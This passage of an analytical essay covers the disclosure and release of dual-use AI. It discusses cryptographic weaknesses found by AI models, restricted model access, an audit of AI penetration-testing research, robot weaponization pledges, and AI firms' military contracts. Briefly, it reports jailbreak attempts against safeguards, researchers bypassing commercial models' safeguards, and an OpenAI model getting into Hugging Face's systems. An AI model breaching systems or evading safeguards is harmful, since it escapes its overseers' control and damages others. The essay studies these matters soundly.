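| What the public learned | The full results | The mathematical results | That weaknesses exist |
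| Remedy | Change or drop the proposal | Use stronger settings and more varied designs | Move to post-quantum standards |

Shevlane and Dafoe's questions help explain the difference between July and December. Defenders can already address the December weaknesses by switching to the post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, but the switch is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. The US and British authorities aim to complete the wider change by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). The same report says that America's adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, and no upgrade can protect messages that have already been copied. In this respect, the weaknesses are more like a pathogen than an ordinary software flaw.

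Attackers would also need a lot of computing power, which rules out most criminals but not a large state. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked the encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. But two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third could too. Withholding the methods probably gives defenders time rather than lasting safety, and rivals learned from the announcement alone that there was something to find. The announcement was still worth making, because few organisations would hurry to replace their encryption without being told why.

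The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts this sort of caution in disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing down discovery itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). People trust a cryptographic system because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, so less research would give them less reason to trust it. She adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their statement.

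By then both companies had reportedly stopped some of this research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused it at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-breaking and eavesdropping agency. VandeHei found it unclear whether all three had done so. The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and to see any significant finding first.

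OpenAI's Sam Altman defended the government's role, saying that encryption was a special case because the government had such a strong interest in it, and that officials were right to decide "who sees what when". VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials also feared that China could steal the companies' work. This is a problem for Goldwasser's distinction, because a laboratory that discovers an attack and tells nobody has still created something that can be stolen.

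The security expert Christopher Soghoian thinks a pause will fail because foreign companies will do the research anyway. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. A Reuters source said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those figures are right, a long pause could let someone else find the next weakness first, and they might not warn anyone.

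Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, also complains that the government won't say which encryption is weak and that the experts who could explain are staying quiet. He says people are panicking as a result, which makes upgrading computer systems expensive. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and he wants NIST, the civilian standards agency, to speak for the government instead of the NSA. His choice of agency is easy to defend because the NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones. Unlike the designers of HAWK, who had good reason to want its weakness repaired, the NSA can benefit from a weakness that stays secret.

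His case for telling the public more is less clear. Naming the algorithms would help organisations decide what to replace first, but it would also show attackers where to look. A better complaint is that the companies' statement gives no date for publishing the methods. Coordinated disclosure normally has a deadline, and without one the secrecy could last long after most systems had moved to the new standards.

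CIRG suggests that AI companies tell cryptographers which systems they tried to break, which ones resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. That would help people choose which systems to move to without giving anyone a method of attack. The list would have to be selective, though, because a complete one would reveal by omission which systems had failed.

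## How AI developers and researchers decide what to release

A paper describing an attack on a cipher helps only readers who can follow it. An AI model that finds such attacks does the work itself, so the person using it needs much less skill. But a developer that hosts its model, running it on its own computers and taking requests from customers, has control that a paper's author lacks. It can see what customers ask for, block some requests, close accounts and withdraw the model.

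A developer gives up this control by publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then download and run a copy. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the loss as permanent. The developer can't monitor or recall private copies, or repair their safeguards. Before release, it can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training. Refusals hardly slowed AISI's testers, who just repeated the request when DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task.

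### GPT-2 and the NeurIPS statements

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. In February it published a small version and held back the full one because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two young researchers had built and published their own copy, so holding back the full model had protected the public only until that copy came out.

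In 2020, OpenAI sold access to a hosted version of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, instead of publishing the weights. Since then, stages of release have mostly differed in who may use a hosted model and with which safeguards. A developer that finds misuse can return to an earlier stage, which OpenAI could not have done once GPT-2's weights were public.

Academic researchers tried a different norm in 2020, when NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required authors to include a statement about their work's broader impact, including possible harms. The next year it replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist on which authors indicate, among many other things, whether they have discussed negative effects on society.

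### Anthropic's two versions of one model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later found the weakness in HAWK, but said it would not make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. In early June Anthropic added about 150 more organisations.

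On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to the selected organisations. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Separate AI systems check requests to Fable, and if a request seems to concern cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and less capable model answers it. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. It admitted the checks also caught harmless requests, and at first they diverted most questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic's November models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, follow the same plan.

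Security workers can now apply for one of three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

| Level | Work it permits | Who can apply | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software and confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks and building tools for them | Organisations only | Up to 75 |
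| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only, reviewed with the US government | Up to 25 |

Individuals have to show a government photo ID. Organisations that want either of the higher levels must attest to background checks and provide evidence about their work. All three levels prohibit extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that cause physical damage.

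This kind of vetting makes sense because the wording of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. A hospital's security team and a thief may ask the same question about the same flaw. Restricting the model also gave defenders a head start. By June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). This is a good use of delay by Shevlane and Dafoe's test, since companies can usually fix a software flaw once they know about it.

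Some outsiders accepted the argument, including the developer Simon Willison, who titled a blog post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Others doubted that the model was so unusual. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports two studies suggesting that small open models could reproduce most of the flaw analyses Anthropic had showcased. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. These findings are compatible because Epoch's tests mostly measure whether a model can build a working attack, a different skill from analysing a flaw.

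### Who decides, and for how long

Restricted access gives the developer power over other businesses. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that OpenAI vets security researchers similarly. A security firm without access may be unable to match a rival that has it. Even an approved firm needs separate permission for each customer product or service that uses the access. Anthropic also competes with some of the firms it vets, because it sells its own security product, Claude Security. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that product now runs on the restricted model.

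Published criteria and a level open to individuals make favouritism harder. But Anthropic still makes the decisions, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The US government helps review only the highest level. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also decide who gets access, which would remove the conflict of interest. It would need staff who understood the models well enough to disagree with the company.

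Anthropic also decides when its own safeguards are good enough. On 2 June it wrote that releasing a model like Mythos to everyone would require robust safeguards that it and, as far as it knew, all other developers "have yet to develop". A week later it called Fable 5's safeguards robust enough for general release. It may have reached that judgment by accepting cruder safeguards, since diverting nearly every biology question is easier than identifying the dangerous ones. But the company gains from an early release. Axios notes that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from their most powerful models while both consider selling shares to the public.

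Outside tests give some support to Anthropic's judgment. The company offered rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards on almost any request, and more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced none. However, AISI made progress towards one in a brief test, so the safeguards were strong but could probably be broken.

Days after the launch, the US government overrode Anthropic's judgment, using export controls to order it to suspend both models. Anthropic restored them only after the government lifted the order. This outside check was enforceable because the models were hosted. The episode also shows that restricted access concentrates power in the government as well as in the company.

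Finally, the head start is short. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking tasks as the best closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months in 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of a closed model released in February. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at 6 to 7 months in October, using the newer GLM-5.3.

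AISI cautions that these figures don't predict how soon an open model will match Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large advance. But even a few months are valuable if defenders use them to fix flaws. Anthropic says its partners now find flaws faster than anyone can confirm, report and fix them. The number of flaws fixed would therefore be a better measure of what the restriction achieved than the 10,000 found.

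### The argument for open weights

Users of a hosted model depend on its developer, as Anthropic's customers learned in June. Someone who has downloaded a model keeps it whatever the developer or a government later decides. AISI lists this as a benefit of open weights. It also lists privacy, because no data goes back to the developer, and the freedom to adapt a model to a particular job. Some safety research requires access to the weights. Open models can also be much cheaper. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with a closed model and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

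Open weights also help defenders whom no company has approved. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when an OpenAI model got into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in the article thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

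The critic's point is strongest for a model that can do something dangerous that no other available model can. Nobody can reverse the publication of its weights, and if publishing them is a mistake, slow defenders will suffer most. If attackers can already download several equally capable models, withholding another would protect hardly anyone and would deprive honest users of its benefits. So a developer might reasonably host a model first and publish the weights later, once equally capable models can be downloaded. But each developer can use the previous developer's release to justify its own, so the whole industry gradually adopts the weakest standard among its members.

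### What researchers report about misuse

University researchers also release AI systems that other people could misuse. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, examined 54 papers about AI agents for penetration testing, in which security workers, with the owner's permission, attack a system to find its weaknesses. The agents choose and carry out the attacks, so anyone who obtains one could use it against a system without the owner's permission. Every paper presented an agent as its main contribution and tested it.

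Happe and Cito found 35 of the papers among 215 results from Scopus, a database of published research. To include work that had appeared only as preprints, they checked 186 papers that cited two early studies in the field, and added another 19. They coded each paper on eleven points, such as whether it mentioned misuse and whether it included advice for defenders. They took these points from the Menlo Report, a widely cited statement of ethics for computing research, and from the 2026 rules of six security conferences. Happe did the main coding, two AI models repeated it, and both researchers reviewed the disagreements.

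| What the paper reported | Share of the 54 papers |
|---|---|
| Precautions to protect the experiment | 91% |
| The possibility of misuse | 57% |
| Code or attack instructions made public | 50% |
| Any advice for defenders | 31% |
| A concrete countermeasure | 15% |

A countermeasure counted as concrete if the researchers had reported a newly found flaw to whoever could fix it, restricted their code for security reasons, or given advice specific to AI attackers. Only eight papers met this standard. If general advice such as "keep systems secure" also counts, 33 percent of the papers qualify.

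Researchers who mentioned misuse were more likely than others to offer at least general advice (52 percent against 9 percent), but not significantly more likely to report anything concrete. Nine papers described getting around a commercial model's safeguards, and none mentioned telling the model's developer. Most researchers took care that their agent didn't damage their own laboratory, but far fewer wrote about protecting anyone else.

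These figures cover only what researchers reported, not everything they did. Some may have withheld their code for safety without saying so, since 43 percent of the papers did not mention whether it was available. On the most generous assumptions, including that every unreleased agent was withheld as a precaution, 70 percent of the papers had a countermeasure. The field is also small, and one of the two early studies was Happe and Cito's own. Most of the agents automated attacks that defenders already knew about, so general advice may sometimes have been appropriate. The 15 percent figure therefore probably makes researchers look more careless than they were, but their silence about broken safeguards is hard to explain, because a short message to the company would have taken almost no effort.

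### Reviewing research before release

Most of the papers appeared before the 2026 conference rules, which are stricter than the NeurIPS checklist. All six conferences can now reject a paper that doesn't comply with their rules. Two of them, USENIX Security and IEEE S&P, require a separate ethics section, which only 37 percent of the 54 papers had. USENIX also requires authors to explain how they will reduce their work's harms, or list the harms that remain.

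Happe and Cito doubt that this will be enough, because authors can satisfy most of the rules by describing possible harms without preventing any. They want conferences to ask authors what concrete steps they have taken and what harm they accept. This is better, since a reviewer can check whether someone has warned a company or restricted access to code. But a conference reviews a paper after the researchers have done the work, and often after they have posted it online. Of the 19 preprints in the audit, 68 percent had released code or attack instructions, and conferences have no control over papers that are never submitted to them.

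Funders can intervene earlier. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), Sahoo, Jain and colleagues suggest that funders pay for certain AI research only if a university committee reviews it before publication, licensing or a commercial partnership. American biologists already work under a similar system. Such a system would have less effect in AI, where private companies build the most powerful models without public grants.

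Sahoo and colleagues also propose writing limits into licences. A university that licenses facial recognition software could forbid its use for mass surveillance of minorities or political opponents, require yearly reports on how the customer uses it, and reserve the right to inspect. This could work on a company that fears a lawsuit, but it would do little to stop a criminal or a foreign security service. Sahoo and colleagues accept that users can lie about their plans or pass on copies. Inspections also cost money, and a university that earns fees from a licence has a reason not to inspect closely.

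### A veto over later uses

Sahoo and colleagues mainly propose an institutional veto. A university committee could block the transfer or deployment of research for military use or abusive surveillance, but could not stop anyone from studying a subject or publishing the results. They give three reasons why ethics statements are not enough. Responsibility is spread among so many people that each can blame the others, institutions that hold back lose money to those that don't, and people can end up filling in paperwork instead of changing the decision.

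Their sample committee has three researchers, two experts in ethics or policy, two representatives of affected communities and a lawyer. Five of the eight must agree to a veto within 30 days, and they have to publish their reasons. Researchers can appeal to a separate board, and the committee reconsiders each veto every year. In one example, the committee could act only if the research applied directly to autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and had a specific link to the military, such as defense funding. Research on how a robot keeps its balance would normally be exempt. The robot with the rifle would normally be exempt too, because its owner fires it by remote control.

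A simple model accompanies the proposal. If *n* people or institutions are involved in a decision, and α is the chance that each one coordinates with the next, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is:

αⁿ⁻¹ / n

With six of them and a 95 percent chance of coordination, the share is about 13 percent. A veto raises the share to 100 percent, but only because Sahoo and colleagues define it that way. The model illustrates the problem of many hands but provides no evidence that a veto would solve it.

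Sahoo and colleagues also argue from precedent, citing nuclear inspections, export controls and the boards that review research on human subjects. Those boards are the closest match, because they operate inside universities and can stop a study. But Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the boards cannot control what others later do with the findings, which the new committees would have to do.

A government or a hostile administrator could use a veto to suppress inconvenient work. Sahoo and colleagues answer that narrow conditions for a veto, public reasons and appeals would limit abuse, and that the alternative is no restraint at all. The last claim is overstated, since export controls and conference rules already impose some restraint. The safeguards are sensible, but they conflict with another of the proposal's aims, giving affected communities real control. Community representatives would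 have two of eight votes, so they could influence a decision but not make or block one.

The veto would also bind only the universities that adopted it, so a company that wanted the technology could look for a more willing partner. And because researchers would still be free to publish, the veto would be much weaker in AI, where they often post a model's weights along with the paper. A committee could refuse to license facial recognition software to a police force, but if the weights were already online, the police could download them.

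## Robots and weapons: principles, pledges and refusals

The university veto that Sahoo and colleagues propose would not affect most robotics, but roboticists have written their own norms. In September 2010 two British research councils brought together engineers, lawyers, artists and social scientists, who drew up five principles for designing, building and using robots. Under the first, which Robohub reproduces, nobody should design robots "solely or primarily to kill or harm humans", except for national security. The other four are that humans, not robots, are responsible for what robots do, that robots should be as safe and secure as other products, that they should not deceive vulnerable users, and that it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for each robot.

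Bryson (2016) recounts in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the academics at the meeting worried most about robots' charisma. People identify with these machines so eagerly that a company or a government could make the robot seem responsible for what its owners did. The principles rule out that excuse, but they offer little guidance about a customer who attaches a rifle to a robot. The designer of the rail did not design a robot "solely or primarily" to harm anyone, but the designer of the gun mount may have broken the first principle. If an army wanted the mount, the exception would probably cover her. The last principle would mainly help the police trace the robot after a shooting.

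Sharkey (2017), in *Why robots should not be delegated with the decision to kill*, challenges the first principle on ethical and legal grounds, focusing on security and armed conflict. The principle's exception for national security is certainly wide, because most weapons development is for governments, which all describe it as national security, and the principle does not designate anyone to challenge that description.

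Nobody enforces the principles either. One of the two councils provides most of the funding for British robotics research, according to Elektor's *Ethical Robots and Robot Ethics*, so it could have made compliance a condition of its grants, but it published the principles to inform debate.

Other codes assign responsibility differently. Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed in 2009 that nobody may deploy a robot unless the people and machines working together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. That rule applies to whoever deploys the robot, in this case the buyer. Under a code drafted at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in 2010, robotics engineers should act so that they would accept responsibility for the uses of anything they help to create. This is the most demanding of the codes, and taken literally it would make designers responsible for uses they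 could not have foreseen. Laurel Riek and Don Howard's 2014 code for human-robot interaction mostly covers the dignity, privacy and emotional needs of the people a robot interacts with, such as patients.

IEEE, the engineering society, has gone furthest towards turning principles into procedures. Its guide *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019) lists awareness of misuse among its general principles. A later standard, IEEE 7000, describes how a design team can identify the people a system could affect, work out which of their values are at stake and turn those values into technical requirements. A team that followed it would have a written record of whether anyone had considered that a robot might be armed with a rifle, and of what the team did about it. But the standard leaves the team to decide what to do, and it is voluntary unless a customer or regulator requires it.

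### The 2022 pledge

In October 2022, six robot makers (Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree) signed an open letter pledging not to weaponize their general-purpose robots or the software that runs them, and not to support anyone else who does (ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*). They also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to explore technical features that would make robots harder to arm. Robert Playter, who then ran Boston Dynamics, said he was concerned about individuals' makeshift attempts to arm robots and asked for laws against misuse (Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022)).

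The letter includes a sentence that resembles the national-security exception of 2010 but is narrower. The firms say they are "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. The signatories therefore do not object to tanks or armed drones, but they still may not put guns on their own robots for an army. They can sell unarmed robots to soldiers and police, who may arm them later. The word "existing" is vague, because improvised armed robots already existed when the firms signed. In 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman by sending a bomb-disposal robot to him with an explosive charge.

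A maker could enforce the pledge through sales contracts that forbid weapons and reserve the right to stop repairs and software updates, or to disable the robot remotely. This works best on an expensive robot whose owner needs the manufacturer's help. A buyer who gets a cheap one second-hand and keeps it offline would be little affected. Open Robotics, known for its free, open-source software, has even less control because the licences let anyone use that software for any purpose.

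No outside body checks whether the signatories keep their word, and the letter sets no penalty for breaking it. Boston Dynamics has since backed a bill introduced in Massachusetts in 2023 that would restrict armed robots, which fits the letter's request for laws. But Unitree made the armed robot that Chinese state television showed with troops. Unitree may not have broken its promise, since an army can buy a cheap robot from a dealer, but the case suggests that reviewing customers "when possible" is weak protection for a mass-market product.

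The pledge is still relevant to two of the four designers. The one who heard about this buyer could have shown her manager a public promise not to support him. The one who thought of rifles and dismissed the concern would have been working for a firm that had promised to look for technical remedies, such as a rail that is harder to adapt.

### Ghost Robotics and Foundation

Ghost Robotics did not sign. Jiren Parikh, then its chief executive, told TechCrunch in 2021 that the firm would not "dictate to our government customers how they use the robots". It instead limited sales to the United States and allied governments.

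Checking buyers is easier than checking uses, and an army, unlike the man with the rifle, has commanders and is bound by the laws of war. But a friendly government can still be careless. El Salvador's government is on good terms with Washington, so a test like Ghost's might not have kept armed robot dogs out of Port-au-Prince, whoever made them. Parikh also said that the firm did not know what its military customers did with the robots. If it chose not to ask, its ignorance is a poor excuse because, as Forge argues, people who avoid looking ahead should not be rewarded for it.

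Foundation, an American start-up that makes humanoid robots, defends arming them as a duty. Its co-founder Mike LeBlanc, a former Marine, has called sending robots to war in place of soldiers a "moral imperative". The company has research contracts with the US military and sent two of its Phantom robots to Ukraine for trials in early 2026.

The philosopher Bradley Strawser made a similar argument for drones in *Moral Predators* (2010). If soldiers are fighting for a just cause, their commanders should not expose them to a risk that achieves nothing, so they ought to use a machine if it can do the same job. The argument holds only if the cause is just and the machine is at least as good as a soldier at sparing civilians. A manufacturer can work on the second condition but has no control over the first, because its robots would protect an aggressor's soldiers just as well.

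Removing soldiers from danger could also make wars easier to start, because voters who would not accept hundreds of deaths might accept hundreds of broken robots. This is a reason to doubt that a product anyone might later buy or copy is a moral imperative in general. It does not defeat Foundation's argument for a country already under attack, such as Ukraine, which did not choose its war.

### Forge's case against weapons research

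Forge thinks nobody should design weapons, even for a country with a just cause. Under his means principle, self-defence can justify making particular weapons for a particular war, but people can reuse a design after the war, in other countries and for other reasons. The designer can neither foresee nor prevent those later uses, so the war cannot justify all of them.

Defenders of weapons research reply that a country can't wait for an attack before it starts designing weapons. New weapons take years to develop, and if only scrupulous engineers refuse, aggressors will have the better weapons. They add that a weapon can do good by deterring an attack, even if nobody fires it. Forge counts deterrence as only a derivative purpose, but preventing an attack is still a benefit. A stronger objection is that a neighbour may see the same weapon as a threat and build more of its own.

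Forge is right that designs outlast wars, but a design can prevent harm as well as cause it. The T-34 helped defeat Nazi Germany before it helped crush two uprisings in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union could have sent other tanks. By Forge's own rule, preventing harm can justify risking it. His case against *all* weapons research therefore needs the further claim that a designer can never have good enough grounds to expect her weapon to prevent more harm than it causes.

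This seems more plausible for some weapons than for others. An air-defence missile can shield an invading army, but it is of little use for terrorising a town. A cheap robot with a gun is useful to almost anyone who wants to shoot people from a safe distance, and a militia could copy it. So Forge's argument is strongest against the designer of the gun mount. She could answer it only if she could keep the design among people likely to use it well.

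### Google's pledge and its removal

AI companies have also had to decide whether to work for military customers. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. That June it published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose principal purpose was to injure people.

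"Principal purpose" is close to Forge's "primary purpose" and has the same limit. A model that analyses images for any customer does not have injury as its principal purpose, even if a customer uses it to find targets. Google also said at the time that it would keep working with the military in other areas, so the pledge did not rule out serving armed forces.

Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security. The staff protest had changed Google's policy, but the change lasted less than seven years because Google could delete its own pledge. By September 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had close relations with the military, according to records that The Intercept had sued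 to obtain (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was about two limits on the use of its models, not military work as such. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, pointed out on 26 February that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The military used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. But the Pentagon now wanted AI companies to agree to "any lawful use", and Anthropic would not drop the two limits, which had always applied to its contracts.

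The first was mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that some of it is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

The second was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei argued that today's models are too unreliable to control them and that the safeguards they need do not exist yet. He did not object to such weapons in principle. He thought they might prove critical to national defence and had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable, an offer Forge would condemn as weapons research.

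According to Amodei, the Pentagon threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, to label the company a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to force it to drop the limits. He observed that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic complained the Pentagon's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on either limit.

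On 27 February the Secretary ordered the label, which lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because of risks such as spying or sabotage. Amodei said the government had never before applied it to an American company. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contracts, began to remove Claude and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. It also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered to do so at nominal cost, so that troops would not lose important tools during combat.

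Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two different laws. The courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin found the measures "illegal and baseless" in late August (ABC News, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Her order permanently blocked them but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the supply chain risk label on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of a new technology fell within the Secretary's responsibility. The majority found "ample support" for the decision, and one judge dissented (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

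On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. By September, with the case unresolved, officials already expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day the Secretary ordered the label, so the military still had a supplier after Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The company claimed that its agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

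The contract wording it published is weaker than the red lines. The contract lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes" and says the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This restriction forbids only what some other rule already forbids, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires testing and appropriate human judgment, but doesn't ban weapons that choose their own targets.

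OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published wording dates the directive in the passage on testing but not in the clause on human control. Readers therefore have to rely on the company's account of how a court would interpret the rest.

OpenAI relies more on technical control. Its models run only in the cloud, with safeguards the company operates and security-cleared staff who help oversee them. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. This is reasonable for a drone that has lost its signal, but less so for a robot with a good connection, which a model in a data centre could steer. Hosting the models does at least let OpenAI see and stop some misuse, which a contract alone can't do.

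The Intercept (2026) noted that OpenAI offered no proof that its limits would hold, and Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's claims about surveillance misleading at best. On 2 March, OpenAI added wording that bars intentional surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies, one of Amodei's main worries. It also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement.

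### Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation

Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI on 7 March over its deal with the Pentagon. She wrote that AI has an important role in national security, but that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got". She said her decision "was about principle, not people" (Oreskovic, 2026, *A high profile OpenAI departure points straight at the Pentagon deal*). In a later post she complained that the company had announced the deal "without the guardrails defined", which she called a governance concern (The Nightly, *OpenAI hardware chief Caitlin Kalinowski resigns over Pentagon AI deal*).

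She therefore objected mostly to how OpenAI had made its decision, not to military work. The company added to the guardrails three days after 27 February, which suggests they had not been settled on that date and gives her objection some support.

Many headlines called her the head of robotics. OpenAI responded in a statement, reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026), that she had been responsible for hardware and operations within the robotics division, was not a researcher and did not lead robotics engineering. Aditya Ramesh led the division. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the company confirmed her resignation and had no plans to replace her.

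The correction matters for judging her responsibility. She had joined in November 2024 to work on hardware, while the deal was for models on classified cloud networks, so her work was probably only distantly related to anything the Pentagon would do with them. On Lepora and Goodin's account, staying would have made her only slightly complicit. By leaving, she gave up any influence inside the company, but unlike Rotblat she could explain her reasons immediately and in public. In November, OpenAI disbanded the robotics team and moved its researchers elsewhere, as its general-purpose models began to run robots (Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). A promise about what those models may control now applies to some tasks that separate robotics software used to do.

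### Should suppliers or governments decide?

The Pentagon objected that a private company like Anthropic should not decide how a country defends itself. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes and would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions (Common Dreams). Voters can remove a government, and courts and legislators can restrain it, but nobody elected Amodei. In practice, a commander who has planned an operation around a model also needs to know that its supplier won't withdraw it halfway through over a contract dispute.

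Amodei accepts much of this. He wrote that the military makes military decisions, that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and that the Pentagon may choose contractors who share its views. His exceptions were general and known in advance, so they were more like a product specification than a veto over operations.

The democratic argument is strong against a company that tries to control what the government does, but weaker against one that declines to take part. Companies are not obliged to help with everything the law permits, and the Pentagon remained free to buy from another company, which it did within a day. "Lawful" is also a low standard when the law is out of date, as Amodei argued about purchased data. The proper remedy is for Congress to change the law, but a company that supplies the government while waiting for that change will have contributed to the surveillance.

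The objection would be harder to answer if Anthropic had been the only possible supplier, because by refusing, it would have decided the matter for everyone. Ghost Robotics' policy has the opposite weakness, because if every supplier leaves all questions of use to the government, nobody who understands the machine's faults has to point them out.

Judge Lin's ruling distinguishes between ending a contract and punishing the company that refused it. Other firms can follow a company's example if it loses only the contract by refusing, but few will if it also loses its business with other military contractors. In the Washington case, Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

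### The UN talks of November 2026

An international treaty would take some of these decisions away from companies and individual governments. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting them at a conference in Geneva that November.

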